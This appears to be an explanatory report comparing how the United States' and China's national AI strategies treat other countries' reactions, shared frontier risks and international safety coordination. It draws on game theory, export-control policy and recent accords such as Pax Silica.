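# How national AI strategies treat other countries' behavior and international safety coordination

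## What national AI strategies are, and how to tell whether they account for other countries

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan setting out its priorities, goals and measures for artificial intelligence. Canada's, issued in 2017, is widely regarded as the first, and China and Finland followed the same year. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) searched 205 states for strategies and found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025. Most of these plans cover research, skills, the use of AI in public services and ethical principles.

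Each government writes its AI strategy for its own country, but much of what it plans for depends on other countries. Its hospitals may use a model built by a foreign company, and a neighbor's subsidies may cancel out the government's own. If a developer anywhere loses control of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), the damage may cross borders. Some strategies recognize that other governments' choices matter and can change, while others mention those governments only in passing or as competitors in a ranking.

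### Definition, numbers and authorship

*Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) defines national AI strategies as "guiding policies to set strategic vision and approaches to AI", with priorities, goals and sometimes a roadmap for reaching them. The definition comes from a 2019 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Some governments call their strategy an action plan, a strategic program or a policy framework.

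Faveri and Bhasin used a stricter rule to count strategies, accepting a document only if it dealt solely with AI and applied to a whole country. This excluded general digital strategies and plans for a single sector, such as Canada's AI strategy for its federal public service. They found 95 countries with a strategy, 30 that were drafting one, and 5 whose governments had called for one.

The total depends on how a national strategy is defined. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers work with the 56 countries that have a "flagship" strategy in the database they run. These include Lithuania, whose government never formally approved the strategy drafted there in 2019, according to EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint review by twelve national audit offices. The same auditors class Israel's effort as a standalone initiative, while Faveri and Bhasin coded an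 Israeli strategy from 2024. The OECD's online Policy Navigator is much broader and lists Canada's newest strategy, *AI for All* (June 2026), alongside a municipal ordinance and a Turkish tool for marking exams. The figure of 95 is a good count under one clear definition, but another definition could add or remove a few countries.

New national AI strategies increasingly come from poorer countries. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, put the total at 89 strategies at the end of 2023, only 6 of them from the least developed countries (*Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, 2025). In 2024, more than half of the new strategies came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

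Committees of officials and outside experts do much of the drafting. One member of Bucher's team, a business school academic, sat on three such committees over six months. Political leaders can overrule the committees: an adviser told Bucher and colleagues that the president of one country imposed the rhetoric. In the twelve countries that EUROSAI examined, economic and education ministries most often help carry out the plan, each in six countries. Only one country named its foreign ministry. This is a small sample, and it covers carrying out plans rather than writing them, but it suggests that people whose job is to predict other governments' behavior seldom work closely on these strategies.

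A national AI strategy mostly announces laws and programs that a government plans to introduce later, and by itself it creates no duties that courts can enforce. One adviser told Bucher and colleagues that the aim was "something like a political mandate for action". Unlike a budget, a strategy also doesn't commit money. Only 45% of the countries that answered EUROSAI's question had a clearly defined AI budget. According to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*, 24 of the 27 EU member states have a strategy, but fewer than half have dedicated funds for it.

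Diplomats prepare a treaty position for other governments, often in private, and fill it with demands, concessions and conditions. The strategy drafters whom Bucher and colleagues interviewed were instead writing for ministries, companies, civil society and the general public, though foreign governments can read the strategies too.

### How one country's AI policy reaches another

One country's AI policies and systems can affect other countries, which economists call a *spillover*. For example, if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, people everywhere can download it, including in countries whose regulators had no say. UNCTAD warns that major economies' AI policies can also influence other countries' options.

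A *public good* is something that one country can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. One example is a published test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus. *Free-riding* means using a public good without helping to pay for it, as when a government relies on that test but spends nothing on developing the next one.

Widespread free-riding produces a *collective-action problem*, in which each party, following its own interest, helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. If every government waits for someone else to pay for tests, there will be too few tests. *Race pressure*, the incentive to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival may get ahead, can lead to the same kind of problem. Two governments may both want companies to test each new model for six months, but both drop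 the requirement because each fears the other might drop it first.

In a *security dilemma*, steps that one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose a state trains a model to find flaws in its own power grid's software. The same model could find flaws in a neighbor's grid. The neighbor cannot tell what the model is for, so it builds one too, and each state now faces a better weapon than before.

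AI makes countries' intentions unusually hard to read because hospitals and armies can use the same chips and models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. They still find the security dilemma useful, and some combine it with the economics of patent races to build formal models of AI competition.

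### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two simple games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, show when states can sustain restraint. States A and B each choose either to *restrain*, by holding back a new frontier model until it passes safety tests, or to *race*, by releasing it immediately. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

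In the prisoner's dilemma, each state most wants to race while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got from mutual restraint.

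The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In this game, each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If B restrains, A should restrain too (4 against 3), and if B races, A should race (2 against 1). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are each stable once both states expect it. If the numbers measure amounts and not just ranks, A does better by restraining whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to restrain. In the prisoner's dilemma there is no such threshold, because racing gives A exactly 1 more however likely B is to restrain.

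What a government should do therefore depends on which game it believes it is in. In a stag hunt, the obstacle is doubt about whether the other side will cooperate, and reassurance can remove it. Shared test results, early warnings of accidents, and *verification*, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, all help. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is not enough, because a state would still race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty greater than 1 for racing, or a long relationship in which a state that races today loses its rival's restraint tomorrow. Verification matters here too, because states can't punish breaches they don't detect.

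A government that mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma will race against a rival that would have held back, and the rival will then race as well. If it instead mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt, it will hold back alone and get its worst outcome. Some governments may believe that neither game describes their situation. One that is sure of winning may prefer an open race to mutual restraint, in which case it sees no collective-action problem to solve.

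### Benchmark, fixture or decision-maker

A government can mention other countries throughout its AI strategy without having a view of what they will do. Often it uses them only as a benchmark, as in "we rank fifth". Bucher and colleagues quote Finland's strategy, which compares Europe with the United States and China: "Europe is very clearly lagging behind". Belgium's drafters also warned of falling behind.

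League tables such as the Government AI Readiness Index encourage the habit. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the index at the consultancy Oxford Insights, rank 195 countries and report that national governments use it as a key benchmark. They moved China from 23rd place to 8th in a single year and think even 8th is probably too low. A government can learn roughly where it stands from such a table, but not what China would do if another country changed its export rules.

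Some texts go further and treat another state as a fixed threat or partner, with statements such as "Country B seeks to dominate AI" or "Country B shares our values". These statements can justify measures from export controls to a joint laboratory, but they leave out how Country B might respond to what the author's government does.

A text contains a model of another state's behavior, in the strict sense, only if it treats that state as a decision-maker who will react. Such a text names the state's options, gives some reason why it would pick one of them, and ties that choice to the government's own measure. A *reaction* is what another state does in response to a measure, as distinct from what it would have done anyway, so a forecast of a reaction should change when the measure changes. "If we tighten export controls, Country B will put more money into its own chips" meets this test, but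 "Country B is building its own chips" does not, because that forecast is the same under any export policy.

The 1946 Baruch Plan illustrates why a country proposing joint control needs to forecast how the other side will see the proposal. The United States proposed that an international organization control dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to one study in Hatz's review, Moscow saw it as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, though maneuvering within the United States and worries about sovereignty also hurt its chances.

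A government may forecast a rival's reactions in order to beat it. This still counts as modeling the rival's behavior, which does not require goodwill.

### The five questions

Five questions apply these distinctions to any strategy. The sample sentences below are all fictitious.

| Does the strategy cover... | A sentence that passes | A sentence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Other states' choices?** | "Our largest neighbor may license frontier models next year, or wait until its own companies catch up." | "We rank fifth in AI talent and aim to be third by 2030." |
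| **2. Their reactions?** | "If we subsidize data centers, our neighbors will probably match us, and we will lose much of the advantage." | "Our subsidies will put us ahead of our neighbors." |
| **3. Spillovers?** | "Criminals abroad can misuse models that our companies release, so our safety reviews will cover harm in other countries." | "We will protect our citizens from unfair automated decisions." |
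| **4. Shared frontier risks?** | "If any developer loses control of a frontier model, every country is in danger, including ours." | "Public offices must check a chatbot's accuracy before they use it." |
| **5. Means of coordination?** | "We will cap the size of training runs if the two leading AI powers do the same and admit inspectors." | "We will work with partners to promote trustworthy AI." |

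The first two questions, about other states' choices and their reactions, are easy to confuse. A text covers choices if it describes another government as having a decision to make. It covers reactions only if it also links that decision to an action by the issuing government.

Spillovers and shared frontier risks differ in who bears the harm. A spillover starts in one country and harms others, and may leave the country that caused it unharmed. A shared frontier risk threatens every country wherever it begins, so even a government concerned only with its own country has a reason to care what happens in foreign laboratories.

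The last question concerns *safety coordination*, meaning joint or matched action by states to reduce risks from frontier AI, such as common tests, incident warnings or agreed limits. The sentence that passes is a *conditional commitment*, a promise to act or hold back if named others do the same, and it provides for verification. A simpler promise to share test results with named governments would also pass. The vague pledge in the last column fails because nobody could show that the government had broken it.

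A "no" to one of these questions is not always a flaw in the strategy. Jamaica's 2024 strategy stresses digital literacy, and a plan to teach people computer skills does not need to predict how China will respond. The index from Iida and colleagues separates "model makers", the handful of countries able to build the most advanced systems, from "model takers", which manage the effects. Failing to address other countries' reactions and international coordination matters most for makers. Spillovers and shared frontier risks are more pressing for takers because these countries are exposed to systems they did not build.

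### What a published text can and cannot reveal

A published strategy shows what a government chose to say, which may differ from what it believes or does. Interviews by Bucher and colleagues show that drafters choose their wording carefully with the audience in mind. Advisers wanted language simple enough for journalists and precise enough for experts, and one said the drafters hoped to calm media "hysteria" about AI. A government may likewise describe a rival as dangerous to rouse voters or win over a finance ministry. The evidence is limited to three interviews and 22 European strategies from 2017 to 2020, but nothing suggests that drafters of newer strategies or in larger countries care less about their audience.

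Omissions are just as hard to interpret. Faveri and Bhasin found national-security goals in only 15 of the 74 national strategies they coded, and they suggest that governments may address these goals in separate security strategies. A defense ministry could have a careful forecast of a rival's response that no public document mentions.

Results also depend on which document a researcher picks. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan for the United States, but note that the government's March 2026 legislative recommendations would place the country elsewhere on their map. Strategies also don't show whether governments carried them out, and Stanford HAI treats its own data on strategies as a measure of policy intent, not actual progress.

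These limits matter more for some of the five questions than for others. A government can forecast other countries' reactions in secret without losing anything, but a conditional commitment works only if the other side knows about it. If a strategy contains no such commitment, diplomats may still have made one privately, but one kept in a secret internal document would have no effect on the other side.

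## The United States: China as the rival to beat

The current American strategy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". The plan covers how allies, undecided countries and chip smugglers would respond to American policy, but includes almost nothing about how China, the policy's main target, would respond. It describes no danger from AI as one that the two countries share.

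### Earlier American texts

In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a companion research plan, followed in December by a report on automation and jobs. Officials treated other countries mostly as benchmarks and research partners. They advised the government to watch for AI milestones abroad, and noted that China had passed the United States in papers on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. They also recommended exchanging information with foreign governments and doing more joint research.

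By 2021 the tone had changed. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its final report that March presented China as a determined rival that could overtake the United States, and recommended keeping American chipmaking at least two generations ahead. It also called for regular high-level talks with Beijing on emerging technologies, and for promises from China and Russia that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

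The commissioners opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because they expected Russia and China to break it and saw no reliable way to check compliance. The 2025 plan contains no forecast of how rivals would behave under an agreement.

Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 aimed to preserve the American lead in AI and protect it from spies. In it, Biden made the government's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that volunteered their frontier models for testing. He also told the State Department to write a strategy on international AI norms, with guidance on dealing with competitors. A classified annex covered adversaries' use of AI, so the public text may understate how much officials had thought about China.

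### What the plan proposes abroad

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he took office, and commissioned the Action Plan. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprints the plan's introduction with comments by the center's researchers. The introduction describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", the White House writes, and will gain economically and militarily. A government that believes this and expects to win has little reason to seek mutual restraint.

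The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Their text, reproduced in AGORA's database entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), names China in only three places: an unfavorable comparison of the American power grid with China's, an instruction to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and a section on Chinese influence in international bodies. Elsewhere it uses the terms "adversaries", "strategic rivals" and "countries of concern".

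The third pillar begins with exports. The White House wants American companies to sell chips, models, software and standards together, as a "full AI technology stack", to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Groups of companies would propose packages to the Commerce Department. Agencies such as the Export-Import Bank would then help arrange deals that meet American security requirements.

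In international bodies such as the United Nations and the G20, American diplomats would argue for rules that promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". According to the plan, too many of these bodies' efforts have favored "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

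The pillar also covers export controls. The Commerce Department would explore using features that report a chip's location, work with intelligence agencies to find diverted chips, and add checks in countries where diversion is likely. It would also extend the controls on chipmaking machines to their components, many of which were not yet restricted. Allies would have to match these measures.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, would evaluate frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with building weapons of mass destruction. It would also check adversaries' models for backdoors, meaning hidden functions that an outsider could exploit.

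The five questions get different answers for China than for other countries:

| Does the plan cover... | Allies and undecided countries | China |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Choices?** | Yes. They can buy American or rival systems, and follow or undercut American export controls. | Barely. China is mostly a benchmark or a fixed threat. |
| **2. Reactions?** | Yes, for both of these choices. | Only evasion of the controls. |
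| **3. Spillovers?** | Very little on harm that American AI could do abroad. | Yes, but only harm that reaches the United States. |
| **4. Shared frontier risks?** | By implication, for engineered pathogens. | No. |
| **5. Means of coordination?** | Yes for export controls. For safety, only a general aim on DNA screening. | None. |

### Reactions the drafters foresaw

The export program is based on a forecast about countries that could buy AI from the United States or China. America's AI Action Plan says that failing to meet their demand would be an "unforced error, causing these countries to turn to our rivals". This is a model of other states' behavior because it ties their choice of supplier to what the United States does.

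The forecast may still be wrong. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the CNAS researchers, sees a tension between publicly calling for American "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments already worry that Washington will use their dependence on American cloud companies as leverage. If Chilukuri is right, some allies will buy less American AI because the plan announces dominance as its goal. The plan doesn't address this possible reaction.

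Countries may also decline to pick a side. A September 2026 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, found that many middle powers were "joining everything", according to Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in that conclusion. The finding also concerns debates over regulation, so it is weaker evidence of whose chips a country buys.

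America's AI Action Plan is most explicit about other countries' reactions in its discussion of allies' export rules. It calls for partners to follow American controls "and not backfill", where backfilling means selling China what American companies no longer can. Each ally has a motive to backfill, because a Chinese buyer who has lost an American supplier will pay well for a replacement. If several allies do so, American companies lose sales and China still gets the goods.

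The plan recommends penalizing allies that backfill, using "tools such as the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs". The rule extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Secondary tariffs are duties that penalize a country for trading with another country. These penalties would change an ally's payoffs, which is necessary for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

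The Biden administration had also put such pressure on allies in January 2025, when it proposed its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of rules on access to AI chips worldwide. The framework "sparked backlash from allies and partners", according to Janet Egan, also at CNAS, and Trump withdrew it. Egan reads the plan's emphasis on exports as a deliberate change of course, but thinks restoring America's reputation as a reliable supplier will take sustained diplomacy.

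The AI Action Plan prepares for only one Chinese response, evasion. It calls for location checks and more inspections to catch the chips that reach "countries of concern" through third countries. It doesn't mention that a Chinese company can use a chip without possessing it. For example, a laboratory in Beijing could rent a chip in a Malaysian data center over the internet, and a location check would correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia.

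### How China responds to chip controls

The plan doesn't discuss what China would do if the controls worked. China could put more money into its own chips, cut off materials that American factories need, or speed up its AI projects. It had already tried cutting off materials in December 2024. The day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of antimony and two materials used in chipmaking, gallium and germanium.

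The strategy comes closest to addressing how China might respond to export controls when it proposes controls on the components of chipmaking machines. These controls make sense mainly if China is trying to build or maintain its own production lines. But the strategy treats Chinese production as a gap to close and does not discuss whether closing it would make Beijing try harder.

Officials were aware of the question. Eight days before the plan came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued on CNBC that selling China some American chips, though not the best ones, would keep its developers dependent on American technology. If the plan had included this forecast of how Chinese developers would react, it would have met the test in the second of the five questions. More detailed forecasts may exist in secret, since the plan directs intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier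 AI projects.

Banning chip sales to China leaves Chinese laboratories with less computing power now, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers the customers who can no longer buy from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. Allowing sales gives the laboratories more computing power and Chinese chipmakers fewer customers. Which policy leaves the United States further ahead in ten years depends on the size of each effect, and a strategy that accounted for how China would respond would at least include an estimate.

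American policy has since mixed the two approaches. The plan refers to "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced AI computing. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, later defended chip exports to China, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. He said winning requires "the best innovation and the most diffusion". He acknowledged that spreading American technology creates more competition, but thought the administration had "struck the right balance". The State Department was then helping review every export license for advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200.

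In November 2026 the government also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Business Times article from the same month, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to rented chips entirely. The forecast assumes a complete cutoff, which may never happen, but it suggests that the controls can slow a leading Chinese laboratory.

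There is also evidence of the opposite effect. According to Science and Technology Daily, the Associated Press reported in June 2026 that American controls had helped China's chipmakers grow faster and had weakened Nvidia in the Chinese market for advanced AI chips. It is hard to tell how much of that growth the controls caused, because Beijing was subsidizing its chip industry years before the first broad American controls in 2022, and some of the growth would have happened anyway.

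Both reports could be right. The controls may slow Chinese laboratories in the next few years while making China less dependent on American chips later. If so, the controls will become less useful as China's need for those chips declines.

### No danger in common with China

America's AI Action Plan takes frontier risks seriously. It says that the inner workings of frontier AI are "poorly understood" and that nobody can reliably predict what a given system will do. It proposes research on interpretability (working out how models reach their answers) and on AI control systems. The reason it gives is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

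The plan's section on testing describes the risks in American frontier models as "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". It presents China as the next country to have a dangerous capability, but never as one that might suffer the same accident as the United States. The plan doesn't consider that a Chinese laboratory might lose control of a model that then harms Americans, or that an American laboratory might do the same to China.

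The plan comes closest to treating a risk as shared in its discussion of biosecurity. AI could help malicious people make pathogens, which would not stay in one country. The plan calls for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, and says it is "essential to work with allies and partners" so that other countries adopt the same tools. China has a large biotechnology industry, so leaving it out of the screening would create an obvious gap.

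Most of the spillovers the plan discusses are effects of other countries' actions on the United States. It warns about Chinese models in American infrastructure and about adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment", but doesn't mention free-riding on safety tests. Other countries will benefit if CAISI publishes its test methods, though the plan doesn't present this as a goal.

Open-weight models cause a spillover in the other direction. The plan encourages American developers to release more of them because they could become global standards. According to the plan, "anyone in the world" can download and modify such models. That includes the adversaries the plan would deny chips, and criminals in countries that have no means of dealing with them. The plan lets developers decide whether to release a model and has no separate measure to address harm abroad.

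The plan proposes a lot of international coordination, nearly all of it meant to keep technology from rivals. It calls for allies to adopt American controls and help write new ones, and it favors agreements among small groups of countries over "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". It offers China nothing, not even test results or warnings of accidents. The United States and China opened a dialogue on AI in 2026, but the plan had set no aims for one.

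One technology in the plan could nevertheless help verify an agreement with China. Chips that report their location help officials catch smugglers, which is the only use the plan discusses, but they could also help inspectors check compliance with a limit on large training runs.

### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as a marked change from the president's mostly hands-off approach. Under the order, officials develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and use them to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". According to another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2026), developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners". The aim is to find and fix weaknesses in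 critical infrastructure before attackers can use them.

The order is formally voluntary and rules out any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until July 1. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

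The order addresses one frontier risk much more concretely than the plan did, but its stated aims are still national. Morgan Lewis lists them as modernizing government and private computer systems, hardening them against "external threats", protecting American intellectual property and building up AI capabilities. Foreign hospitals and power companies use much of the same software as American ones, so they could benefit from many of the same fixes, but whether they get them in time depends on how soon American officials and companies share what they find.

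### An accord on supply chains

The alliance the plan called for has taken shape as Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. By June 2026 it included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At a summit that month, 35 economies signed a statement on AI that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) reported.

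Two months later the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signers to choose between the American coalition and a rival framework from Beijing, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). The report is short and cites no source for the letter. If it is accurate, Washington was by then ready to demand the choice that the plan's drafters had only predicted.

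On November 15, 2026, a smaller group of ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) and Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) both give this list. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, incorrectly puts the number at nine.

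According to the Times of Oman, the governments agreed to protect infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems, as well as sensitive technology whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile party a military, intelligence or economic advantage. They also proposed five working groups on subjects including supply chains, AI adoption, and security and resilience.

The signers affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", which describes a collective-action problem. If nine countries guard a technology and a tenth lets it leak, the efforts of the nine don't protect it, so each country has less reason to guard it unless it trusts the others. The American government therefore understands such problems well enough to build a coalition around one. But the coalition addresses theft, disruption and economic pressure, and its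 categories of protected assets do not cover harm from a member's own frontier models.

The commitments are also loose. The declaration leaves open how governments will carry them out, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The State Department has announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund and proposed up to $50 million for a system that would verify cargo cryptographically, starting in Panama. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the Panama money. Bean notes that critics call Pax Silica non-binding and unfocused, but considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

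The declaration does not name China, but Beijing had little doubt that its language on economic coercion and "non-market policies" referred to China. China's Foreign Ministry responded that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should form exclusive blocs around it. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily added that China would not "surrender control over critical technologies and capabilities to others". In this security dilemma, ten governments describe their accord as protection, while the Chinese newspaper cites it as a reason for China to keep control of its own technology.

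### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of the American approach argue first that a lead in AI protects the country that holds it. In a July press release (White House, 2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable", arguing that American dominance would protect the country's economy and security. If one country will have the strongest AI for cyberattacks and weapons design, Americans have good reason to want it to be theirs.

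A lead also gives the United States warning. If American models are a preview of what adversaries will have later, American testers will usually find a dangerous capability before an enemy can use it. For example, if the lead is six months and a new model turns out to be good at breaking into water systems, engineers have about six months to fix those systems. The June 2026 order applies this reasoning, although it provides for only 30 days of early government access.

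The argument most relevant to safety is that a country well ahead can slow down without losing its lead. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the United States give up part of it, if necessary, to get safety right. A country twelve months ahead could spend three months on safety tests and still be first, while one only two months ahead would fall behind and so be tempted to skip them.

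That argument works only if the leader uses some of its lead to work on safety, and the plan doesn't provide for this. It names no test result that should delay a model. It treats regulation mainly as "red tape" that endangers American leadership, and calls for the country to innovate faster than its competitors however far ahead it is.

The American lead may also be harder to keep than the plan implies. Caleb Withers at CNAS wrote in July 2025 that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in both capability and use, and he agreed with the White House that the United States should try to catch up. But if it does so by publishing stronger models, its rivals can download them too.

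Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission, raised a more basic objection four months before the plan came out. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that seeks a monopoly on superintelligent AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. A rival that fears permanent inferiority has little to lose by trying. The three still favor strict controls on AI chips and more chipmaking in the United States, so they accept much of what the plan proposes, but they reject the assumption that China would not interfere while the United States pursued dominance.

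## China: self-reliance at home and cooperation abroad

In plans for its own officials, China's government treats AI as a field of international competition and tells ministries to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology. In statements for foreign governments, it presents AI as a benefit that all countries should share and proposes managing the risks together. The government acknowledges in both sets of documents that countries have some AI risks in common, but neither set includes a forecast of how other states would react to Chinese policy or a safety promise that a foreign government could check.

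### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017 (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). It wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve some world-leading results by 2025, and become the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that the core industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025. If both figures cover the same companies, China reached the target five years early.

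China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan called AI "a new focus of international competition". It said the major developed countries were introducing AI plans to become more competitive and protect their security, and were trying to take the lead in science and technology. It concluded that China had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" itself. The plan acknowledged Chinese weaknesses in areas including basic theory, core algorithms, software and high-end chips. It predates the first broad American chip controls by five years, so China's pursuit of self-reliance can't be only a response to them.

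The plan describes what other states were doing and treats their AI plans as a trend that would continue whatever Beijing did. It doesn't mention that other governments might speed up in response to its public goal of leading the world by 2030, or to its section on moving civilian AI quickly into national defense. By 2021 the American commission on AI was presenting China as a determined rival and recommending steps to stay ahead. Each side had cited foreign progress as a reason to pursue its own, as states do in a security dilemma.

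The State Council acknowledged shared problems in a single sentence near the end of the plan, promising to study "major international common problems such as robot alienation and safety supervision" and to cooperate on AI laws and international rules. It didn't explain "robot alienation" there. In Chinese political writing, "alienation" can mean that something people made has come to dominate them, so the drafters may have been thinking of a loss of control.

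A different chapter, on resources for industry, proposes setting up international AI organizations and writing international standards jointly. It also encourages Chinese companies to buy firms and open research centers abroad, and to spread AI through the Belt and Road, China's program of investment and infrastructure in other countries. The idea of an international AI body therefore first appeared as part of a plan for commercial expansion, separately from the sentence on safety.

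### Foreign controls, but no named country

In August 2025 the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (English translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025), which tells provinces and ministries to spread AI through nearly every part of the economy. It calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

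The opinions support breakthroughs in AI chips, the software that runs on them and very large computing clusters. They do not explain why China needs its own chips, and they do not mention the United States, foreign technology controls or the trouble Chinese companies had buying the best chips.

The government was more direct in the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that it was the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the drafters warned that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" and that rivalry between major countries was more intense than ever. Under a heading about winning a "battle", they promised "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software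 and other technologies.

The chapter on national security also promises stronger efforts against sanctions, interference and "long-arm jurisdiction". Beijing uses this last phrase for laws that one country enforces outside its borders, above all American ones such as the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Even so, the plan doesn't name the United States in its chapters on AI, core technologies, foreign policy or national security. Beijing may have wanted to keep relations open, since the plan also promises to promote "coordination and sound interaction among major countries".

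America's AI Action Plan doesn't discuss how China would respond to chip controls. The Five-Year Plan gives a partial answer, which is that China would put more public effort into its own chips and prepare to counter sanctions. But it doesn't discuss how the United States would respond if China's chipmakers succeed. Washington might tighten its controls to slow them down, or relax them because they no longer work, and Chinese planners would want to know which is more likely.

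The plan also gives some evidence about pressure to race toward artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as China's first major national policy document to mention such AI, and adds that a race to build it has become a driving force of American technology policy. In EUCLERA's translation, the plan's paragraph on algorithms includes a promise of "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". It sets no deadline and does not mention beating anyone. This suggests that Beijing is not racing toward general AI, but the evidence is weak because the same chapter calls for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters, which would help in such a race.

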